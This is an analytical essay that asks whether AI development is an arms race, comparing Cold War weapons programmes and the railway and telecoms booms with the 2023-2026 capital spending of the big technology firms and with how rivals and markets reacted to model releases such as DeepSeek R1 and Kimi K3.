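Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended. If so, they would have learned nothing new from inspections in the United States, although such inspections would have made it harder to mislead everyone else. Inspections in the Soviet Union might have been more useful, but inspectors would have had to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory with similar equipment. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet programme existed or whom it was meant to attack, though many of the scientists they interviewed thought the target was China.

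The case supports the premise that slowing down would not slow a rival, but the United States lost little by stopping. American officials had concluded that biological weapons had little military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A rival that continues may be gaining a lead that is not worth matching.

### Statistical studies of arms races

Four famous cases cannot show what usually happens. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical patterns in military budgets, beginning with Richardson himself. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War:

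| Year | Combined budgets (£ million) | Rise from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | – |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

His equations predict that the yearly rise increases linearly with total spending, and the figures fit well. Each rise is close to 0.73 times the amount by which spending exceeded £194 million. In his terms, reactivity exceeded the burden of arms by 0.73, so the race would never have settled.

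But there are only four increases to fit, and adding the budgets together hides who was reacting to whom. The total would look the same if each government had been accelerating its spending for its own reasons.

Later researchers who examined budgets separately often found weak reactions to rivals' spending. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) compared explanations for military spending in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that domestic politics and economics explained it better than rivals' budgets did. Paul Dunne and Ron Smith (2007) reviewed the econometric work and found some support for a Richardson-type relationship between India and Pakistan, though the result depended on the years chosen. Studies of Greece and Turkey contradict one another.

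The main difficulty is that two budgets can rise together without either government reacting to the other. If the price of oil doubles, for example, two neighbouring oil exporters may both buy more tanks because both have more money. A nearby war can frighten both into spending more. Domestic politics can have the same effect, since shipyards and armed services in every country lobby for orders. Comparing the timing of the increases helps a little, but governments often respond to what they expect a rival to build, so the response may come before the rival spends anything.

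The opposite mistake is also possible, because evenly matched rivals in the contest model hardly react to each other's budgets. Researchers would learn more from an event that changed one state's budget for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as a domestic banking crisis, but such events are rare.

#### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

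Critics objected that Wallace had counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. His index of arms races could also give a high score when only one side was building up quickly. Paul Diehl (1983) merged the duplicated cases and counted a build-up only when both sides were arming. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up beforehand.

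Newer studies fall between these results. Susan Sample (1997) found that mutual build-ups make a dispute more likely to become a war, but the link is much weaker after 1945, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied long-standing rivals, including those not already in a dispute, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

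Such a correlation does not show that arms races cause wars, because governments that expect to fight also buy weapons. In a 1914-1918-online article on the naval race between Britain and Germany, Bönker concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but left the two countries more distrustful and with less room for diplomacy.

### Britain's railway boom

Companies have also raced to build things, and the most important premise in their case is that the leader wins a large prize. British railways seemed to offer one in the 1840s, when early lines were paying good dividends and the first company to connect two cities could expect to keep most of the traffic.

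Parliament had to approve each new line, and in 1846 it passed 263 railway Acts. Companies never built about a third of the mileage authorised during the boom, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the railway and telecoms booms, puts railway investment in 1847 at almost 7% of Britain's national income.

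Established railway companies often promoted branch lines mainly to keep competitors out of their territory, and Parliament approved several routes between the same places. The economic historian Mark Casson (2009) designed a hypothetical network to carry the traffic of 1914 and estimated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have provided much the same service as the 20,000 miles Britain had by then. That suggests about a third of the network was unnecessary, though Casson had the benefit of hindsight, and a single planner might have built more slowly.

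Shareholders took most of the losses. They typically paid a small deposit for each share, and the company could demand the rest as construction went on. Many had to pay after prices had begun to fall, and by 1850 railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their peak value. Passengers and manufacturers did much better, because they gained a national network, including many lines still in use today, that investors had already paid to build.

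### The telecoms build-out

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the US telecoms market to more competition just as the internet was spreading. Over the next five years, companies laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre, counting each strand separately, and borrowed much of the money. By a widely quoted estimate from 2001, less than 5% of the capacity was in use.

That figure overstates the waste. Most of the cost of laying a cable is digging the trench, so a company that has dug one may sensibly put in far more fibre than it needs. Better equipment also let each strand carry much more data. But many companies dug trenches along the same routes, each expecting to win a large share of the same customers.

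They also relied on the same bad information. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in 1998 that it was roughly doubling each year. WorldCom was also falsifying its accounts, and the legal scholar Gregory Sidak (2003) argued that its false reports encouraged rivals to over-invest. A competitor that took WorldCom's figures seriously was in a similar position to an American official reading Khrushchev's boasts.

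WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. That month, the head of the US communications regulator told Congress that the telecommunications industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and nearly 500,000 jobs. Shareholders, lenders and employees suffered, as did the equipment makers that had lent customers money to buy their products.

The fibre remained, and new owners could buy it cheaply. Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22 billion when it went bankrupt, sold a 61.5% stake for $250 million. Later internet companies benefited from the low price of transmitting data, but the investors who had paid for the cables got little of that benefit.

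The BIS has compared the AI boom to the canal, railway and internet booms. In a passage quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*, it says that all three ended with investment reversing and economy-wide recessions. These are some of the most famous booms, so they cannot show how often heavy investment in a new technology ends that way. AI companies may leave less behind if they fail, because an AI chip can be outdated within a few years, while a railway embankment lasts for more than a century. The buildings and power connections around the chips will last longer than the chips themselves.

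### Where AI differs

Dreadnought battleships had almost no use except in war or as a threat of war. AI systems write software and answer customers' questions, so their developers would have reasons to build them even without a rival. A competitor's exit would therefore weaken the motive for building AI less than the motive for building battleships. An agreement to slow down AI development would also have a larger drawback than one to limit battleships, because people would have to wait longer for useful products.

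The German and British parliaments had to approve the money for each warship, so Britain could have slowed its own naval building by passing a smaller budget. Private companies pay for most frontier AI with money from customers, investors and lenders, so a government that wanted to slow them down would have to pass a law restricting them. But a company's investors can withdraw without any agreement between states, as telecoms investors did after 2000.

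AI developers can also copy each other quickly. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with the help of spies, while Chinese AI developers trail American ones by roughly six to eight months. A short lead is worth less unless the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage. And when followers learn from the leader's models, the leader's progress speeds up theirs, much as Britain reduced its own lead over Germany by launching HMS Dreadnought, which made Britain's older battleships obsolete.

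AI competition also differs from most arms races because the technology could harm its own developer. A country that built too many battleships wasted money, but the ships did not endanger its own ports. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer comparison. In 1979 one of its military plants, in Sverdlovsk, accidentally released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and several villages, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. An AI company that hid an accident to protect its position could likewise leave its rivals and the public unaware of a danger they might share.

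## The record of corporate spending on AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $416 billion in 2025 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets (capital expenditure, or capex). By October 2026, they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The figures below are rounded and in billions of dollars, and the last row shows the companies' plans.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
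|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | 159 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 154 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026 (plans) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The investor Charles Fitzgerald compiles these accounts on his site, Platformonomics. The 2025 figures come from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and most of the 2023 and 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates it reports. The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). The 2022 total comes from the fund manager Vanguard's series *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which also gives a 2023 total of $154 billion.

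Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45%, but Amazon and Meta cut theirs and Alphabet's hardly changed. Epoch AI found that the combined capex of these four companies and Oracle grew by 72% a year between spring 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months. The 2026 plans imply similar growth, of 73% to 78%.

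Some of this money is not spent on AI. About $38 billion of Amazon's 2025 capex went to businesses other than cloud, for items such as warehouses and trucks. Capex also leaves out some AI spending. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so it will record most of the cost as rent rather than capex.

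### How estimates for 2026 grew

Newspapers have published several totals for 2026, and they do not all cover the same companies:

| Date | Total ($ billion) | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | More than 630 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft |
| April | 695–725 | The same four |
| July | 720–745 | The same four |
| October | 720–740 | The same four |
| October | Up to 828 | The same four and SpaceX |

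The February total is from Angelo (2026) and the April one from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The $828 billion figure, from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), is higher than July's $745 billion only because it includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. For the original four companies, the top of the range fell by $5 billion between July and October.

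An accounting change also hid part of the rise earlier in the year. In July Microsoft lowered its capex forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it would spend. Fortune (2026) explains that the company had decided its data-centre buildings would last 25 years instead of 15, which moved some future leases out of capex. Under the old rules, the July total would have been $760 billion, and the increase since April $35 billion rather than $20 billion.

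Some of the increase buys no extra computing power. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan to higher prices for components such as chips. When companies bid for the same scarce parts, they can raise one another's capital spending without building more.

The boom is large enough to show up in national accounts. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US businesses' investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from a steady average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Software investment has grown no faster than it did before ChatGPT. The national figures cover all businesses but only investment in the United States, while the company totals include data centres abroad.

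### Chinese companies and the AI labs

Chinese companies spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. Tencent's capex in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion). ByteDance, a privately owned company, reportedly planned at the end of 2025 to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. These figures cover different years, but together they come to roughly $50 billion a year, about what Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026.

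This spending gap shows that a developer can stay within six to eight months of the frontier without matching its rivals' budgets. Chinese companies may care just as much about keeping up. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and they might spend much more without those limits.

The American AI labs have mostly rented their computing power, but they are now paying for their own data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. The plan was a statement of intent, and adding it to the hyperscalers' totals could count some spending twice, because the cost of a Stargate site built by Oracle can appear in Oracle's own capital spending.

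In a filing that Klein quotes, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure to depend less on cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to get around shortages, and to secure enough computing power to develop frontier models. None of these reasons mentions a rival. But the computing power needed for a frontier model depends on what other labs are building, so rivalry could be behind the third reason.

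### Executives' reasons

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for heavy spending on an earnings call in July 2024. He said that under-investing was a much greater risk for the company than over-investing. Even if Alphabet built too much, he said, the infrastructure would last a long time and other parts of the business could use it.

A short calculation shows what this argument requires. Suppose an idle data centre costs its owner $1 billion, while lacking one that customers want costs $3 billion in lost profit. If p is the chance that customers will want it, the company should build when

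p × 3 > (1 − p) × 1,

which is when p is above 25%. A company with no competitors could reason the same way, because it too loses sales when it runs out of capacity. Competition matters if customers who go elsewhere never come back. If the loss would be only $1 billion without rivals and $3 billion with them, rivalry lowers the chance at which building pays from 50% to 25%.

The calculation also assumes that spare capacity can be put to other uses. Alphabet has since become less sure of this, warning investors that in a downturn it may be left with capacity it cannot easily redeploy.

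Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has talked more openly about leading in AI. In early 2025, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, he argued that Meta needed to spend heavily on chips and infrastructure to secure its lead. In a September interview that year, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of doing too little was higher.

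Other executives mostly talk about customers. In February 2026 Pichai said Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion to meet customer demand and take advantage of growing opportunities, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. Andy Jassy of Amazon told analysts in October 2026 that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity". He admitted that spreading the capital spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said this was not realistic for Amazon. He expected the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

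These statements are weak evidence of motive. Investors are more likely to approve of a data centre that already has customers than one built to match a competitor, so a chief executive has reason to emphasise demand whatever the company's actual motive. Zuckerberg's remarks are a little more convincing because they are less reassuring to shareholders.

### Did rivalry cause the rise?

Spending could have grown this fast for several reasons, and each predicts something different:

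| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Customer demand | Companies with more orders build more, whatever their rivals do |
| Cheaper AI | Use grows by enough to outweigh the fall in price |
| Tax rules | Spending rises once the law changes, in every industry that buys equipment |
| Easy finance | Spending falls when lenders and shareholders become reluctant |
| Rivalry | A company raises its plans after a rival does, even if its own orders have not changed |

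The evidence for demand is strong. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In July Microsoft had $678 billion of contracted future revenue, 84% more than a year earlier. That month, S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet was so short of capacity that it was using other companies' more expensive data centres. A company in that position would want to build more data centres even if it had no competitors.

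However, some of that demand may itself come from a race between AI labs. If Anthropic rents more of Google's chips to keep up with OpenAI, Google's capex rises because of a rivalry in which Google Cloud is only the supplier. Such rivalry probably doesn't explain all of the cloud companies' orders. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the latest quarterly growth in the company's backlog had come from companies other than frontier AI labs.

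Falling costs are hard to separate from demand because lower prices are one reason people use more AI. Meta expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If people then use it 15 times as much, Meta will need more computing power, but if they use it five times as much, Meta will need less. Testing this explanation would take detailed figures on prices and use, which companies mostly do not publish.

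Tax rules can explain only a small part of the rise. A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner, and that autumn Alphabet (2025) listed it among the influences on its cash flow. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $2.1 billion in the first year if it deducts the whole cost at once, or $0.42 billion a year if it spreads the cost evenly over five years. The total is the same, so the company gains only by having the money earlier. The boom also began before the law, with Alphabet raising its capex by 63% and Microsoft by 83% in 2024.

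Easy finance explains the size of the boom better than it explains the start. Alphabet could pay for its earlier data centres from the cash its businesses generated, but in June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. Without willing investors, it would have had to build more slowly.

Tax rules and access to finance also do not explain why so few companies sharply increased their capital spending on technology. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the surge was limited to fewer than six of them over two years. Hundreds of others were subject to the same tax law, and many could have borrowed cheaply.

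Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by customer demand. Meta had no cloud business when it raised its capex by 84% in 2025, so it could not point to a backlog of orders as Microsoft did. AI helps it choose which advertisements people see, but Fitzgerald doubted that better advertising could justify hundreds of billions of dollars. Customer demand probably accounts for much of the growth at Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but fear of falling behind is a more plausible motive for Meta.

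### What a test would need

No published study appears to have tested whether large AI companies change their capital spending in response to each other's. Yu and colleagues compared companies' capital spending with how deeply they had adopted AI, found no significant association, and made no claims about causes. The BIS estimate of over-investment assumes competition rather than testing for it.

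In 2021 Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Laurent Frésard found that American companies in general tend to invest more when their competitors do. Good news about a market makes everyone in it invest, so they separated that effect from the influence of competitors by looking at competitors' other competitors. Suppose company A competes with B, and B also competes with C in a market that A does not serve. If something that affects C changes B's investment, and A's investment then changes too, A is probably responding to B.

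This method would be hard to apply to the hyperscalers, because they all compete with one another and depend on the same chip makers. There are also only four of them, so their quarterly reports produce just 16 observations a year, and a single piece of news, such as a breakthrough at OpenAI, can affect all four at once.

Announcement dates are weak evidence that one company's spending plans caused another's. On 4 February 2026 Alphabet announced plans to spend up to $185 billion, when analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). Amazon announced $200 billion the next day. Amazon could hardly have redrawn its budget overnight, so the two companies had either seen the same demand or guessed what the other would do. Actual spending responds even more slowly. After Google's managers declared an emergency over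 ChatGPT, more than a year passed before the company began building data centres much faster.

A good test would therefore look at companies' plans rather than their payments. As with military budgets, it would also need an event that changed one company's plans for reasons unrelated to its rivals. For example, a local government might refuse planning permission for several of Amazon's data centres, or a fire might destroy a site. Researchers could then check whether Microsoft and Alphabet built less than they had planned.

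The closest example so far of a company holding back is Microsoft's pause in late 2024, when it slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that its capex growth would slow. It reversed course a quarter later. Its rivals did not slow down. In 2025 capex grew by 61% at Amazon, 74% at Alphabet and 84% at Meta. This fits the arms-race premise that rivals will continue even if one company holds back. But the pause was short, and its cause is unclear. Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI's orders may have moved to other suppliers, giving them a reason to build more. Also, evenly matched companies in the contest model hardly react to a small cut, so the lack of a response does not rule out rivalry.

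### Apple

Apple did not follow the others. Its capex was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, less than a fifth of Meta's. Yu and colleagues gave every one of the seven largest American technology companies except Apple their top score for AI adoption from 2023 onwards. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base its own model on Google's Gemini instead of building a frontier model to compete with it. According to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026), Apple is also one of more than 100 large customers running AI on Google's chips.

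Meta is a better comparison for Apple than Amazon or Microsoft, because those two rent out computing power and had orders to fill. In 2025 neither Apple nor Meta had a cloud business, and both were highly profitable and subject to the same tax law. Cloud orders, finance and tax therefore cannot explain why Meta spent $72 billion and Apple $13 billion.

The difference seems to come from what each company thought it would lose by being behind. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and it can put another company's model on them. Zuckerberg has wanted Meta to have "industry-leading levels of compute" and to build its own models. If this explanation is right, a rival's progress does not force a large technology company to match the rival's spending. Its managers must first decide that they need to own the technology, and Apple's managers decided that they could rent it. Two companies are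 too few to be confident about this, and Apple's managers may yet change their minds.

### Investors push back

By the autumn of 2026, AI spending had used up most of the cash that the largest technology companies generate. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of $62 billion over the year to September, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier.

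Alphabet's results on 28 October showed a quarterly profit of $26.2 billion, but its capital expenditure of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash from its operations, Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

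Alphabet's share price fell by 12.64% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Capex contributed to the fall, but so did Google Search revenue, which had grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%. The shortfall worried investors who think AI chatbots are taking Search's users. On 30 October the sell-off spread, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Of the five companies in the $828 billion total, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow that quarter.

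None of the four companies had cut its spending plans to satisfy investors. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Alphabet and Amazon left theirs unchanged. Alphabet said its capital spending would increase significantly in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more".

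Alphabet announced its spending plans before its shares fell, so those plans cannot show how it will respond to the fall. The forecasts it gives with its next results, early in 2027, will be a better test. If easy finance was the main cause of the boom, companies should scale back once shareholders and lenders resist. If customer demand or rivalry matters more, they may accept a lower share price and keep spending.

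Alphabet could not cut its spending quickly even if its board wanted to. At the end of September, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that some of these commitments extend beyond 2031. They could discourage rivals from building, as in the preemption model, but they also oblige Alphabet to keep paying if demand is weaker than expected.

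## How companies and markets react to a rival's new model

Releasing a model takes much less time than building a data centre, so a company can respond to a rival's launch within days. Researchers look for such responses with event studies. They record competitors' actions and changes in share prices after a surprise release, and estimate what would have happened without it.

That last step is the hardest because AI companies release models so often. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 338 releases between January 2025 and October 2026, about one every two days. A competitor will therefore release a model within a week of almost any launch, whether or not it is responding to that launch. A change of plan is better evidence of a response, especially if the company has to give something up to make it.

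### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google's managers soon declared a "code red", an internal emergency in which staff put off other work. According to Goldman (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March.

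Google could move quickly because Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model it had first shown in May 2021 and had let a limited number of people try since August 2022. Google could already build a chatbot, so ChatGPT probably changed only the release date. The hurry also hurt Alphabet's shares, which fell by almost 8% on 8 February 2023 after a mistake about a space telescope appeared in an advertisement for Bard.

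Google's slower responses probably mattered more. In April 2023 it merged its two AI divisions under Demis Hassabis, and co-founder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned to technical work. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes these changes as reorienting the company to win in AI. The result was Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT.

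OpenAI may have released ChatGPT in anticipation of a rival's launch. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that a competitor would release a chatbot first. A study that started on ChatGPT's release date would miss any such reaction.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science, at a far lower price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the price per million output tokens (short pieces of text) as $2.19 for R1 and $60 for o1-preview.

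DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips because of US export controls, said that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. Stanford University's AI Index had estimated that training GPT-4 cost $79 million. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted it.

In the following two weeks, OpenAI cut its prices twice, released a reasoning model called o3-mini and launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes o3-mini as a response to R1, but R1 is very unlikely to have changed the model's release date. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, and on 17 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be out in about two weeks. It came out on 31 January.

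R1 did affect other plans. Altman wrote on 27 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", though he did not say which ones or by how much. Mercer and colleagues, writing days after the launch of Deep Research, thought it was too early to tell whether OpenAI had rushed its release. AI prices were already falling quickly, so the price cuts might have come without R1, just a little later.

Taboga sees open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as part of the American response. Google and Nvidia are poor examples because both had released open-weight models before R1. Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia released a Nemotron model that June. OpenAI is a better example because it had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after R1's release, Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history"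 on open models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025.

President Trump responded too, calling R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Mercer and colleagues quote the White House's AI adviser as saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Trump's remark is an argument for competing harder, but the adviser's claim implies that doing so would also help DeepSeek.

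### Gemini 3, November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". In a memo, he postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI CEO declares "code red" as Gemini gains 200 million users*). Delaying these projects is stronger evidence of a reaction than releasing a new model would be, because OpenAI had been counting on some of them for revenue.

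OpenAI's code red was due to last eight weeks, and Kahn and colleagues report that the company had declared earlier ones over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. A code red moves staff and computing power from other projects to the threatened product. It doesn't necessarily increase the company's total investment, so a researcher looking only at OpenAI's budget could miss the response.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image generator five days later. Accounts differ on why GPT-5.2 came out when it did. Tom Warren of The Verge (reproduced by TechYes) wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December but brought the date forward because of competitors. 9to5Mac gives the new target as 9 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, denied that the code red was the reason for releasing the model that week, though she said the code red had helped. According to Fortune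 (2025), she told reporters that OpenAI had been building the model "for many months".

Both accounts imply that OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 appeared, so they disagree only about a shift of days or weeks in the release date. Warren relied on unnamed sources, while OpenAI had a reason to avoid looking alarmed. The time between releases does not settle the question. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, compared with 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but OpenAI also left only 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, after the code red was due to end.

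Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3. S&P Global (2026) writes that Google's release "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic could not have trained a model in six days, so Gemini 3 could have changed little about Opus 4.5 besides its launch date.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

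### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 was a surprise. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model so close to the best American ones was still six months away.

Other new models soon followed K3. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 on 19 July, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Taboga counts the Google and Anthropic models as competitive responses and notes that Opus 5 overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

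But Anthropic was releasing models so often that summer that Opus 5 could easily have come out then anyway. Its main releases were on 28 May, 9 June, 30 June and 24 July, an average of 19 days apart. At that rate, any eight-day period has roughly a 40% chance of including one. The gap before Opus 5 was the longest of the three, so there is no sign that Anthropic sped up. According to Valletta Software's blog post *Claude Opus 5 Next Week* (2026), a leak had led some people to expect Opus 5 soon even before K3 appeared.

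Opus 5 cost half as much as Anthropic's stronger Fable 5. Business customers had already been complaining about large bills, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026), so its price may not have been a response to K3's low price.

Some commentators think American companies keep finished models in reserve to respond to rivals. Taboga found no public evidence that confirms this. Speculation about unreleased models is common. For example, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes one analyst's theory that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train the next model.

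Companies sometimes have a finished model weeks before its general release. Google gave selected organisations access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two weeks before everyone else. A company with a finished model can move its launch date, but it may also be waiting because it is still testing the model or lacks the computing power to serve it.

Moonshot itself ran short of computing power. In the 48 hours after the launch, requests far exceeded its forecasts and brought its computers close to their limit, TechNode (2026) reports. On 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to protect the service for existing customers. A company can therefore match its rivals' models but lack the computing power to take many of their customers. Publishing K3's weights on 27 July offered a partial solution by letting other companies run the model on their own computers, though Moonshot may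 earn less from those users.

American officials again alleged distillation when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June but withdrew it from 12 to 30 June, so it had been on sale for only about 19 days when K3 came out. A researcher quoted in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* thought that was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

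### What share prices show

Taboga compares share prices around the two Chinese releases:

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

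The American market as a whole fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks investors treated R1 as news about costs. They expected cheaper models to need fewer chips, so they sold shares in Nvidia and other chip companies.

K3 was not unusually cheap. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Taboga therefore interprets K3's release as news of another supplier offering nearly the best models at nearly the usual price. That would hurt companies that depend on selling similar models, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba also builds models but has large businesses in other areas, and its shares hardly moved.

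Taboga warns that other news affected prices in both periods. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. This news could have hidden part of the reaction or exaggerated it, so the table does not give even a maximum for the effect of either release.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether investors would have sold them after R1 too. Also, the R1 figures cover one trading day, a week after the release, while the K3 figures cover two days, starting with the release. Taboga chose the R1 day because commentators said prices had moved then, which makes a reaction easier to find.

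Demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months, so any investors who sold Nvidia because they expected it to were wrong about that period. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of AI through the OpenRouter marketplace grew from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share from the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold. These figures don't show whether chip demand would have grown even faster without R1.

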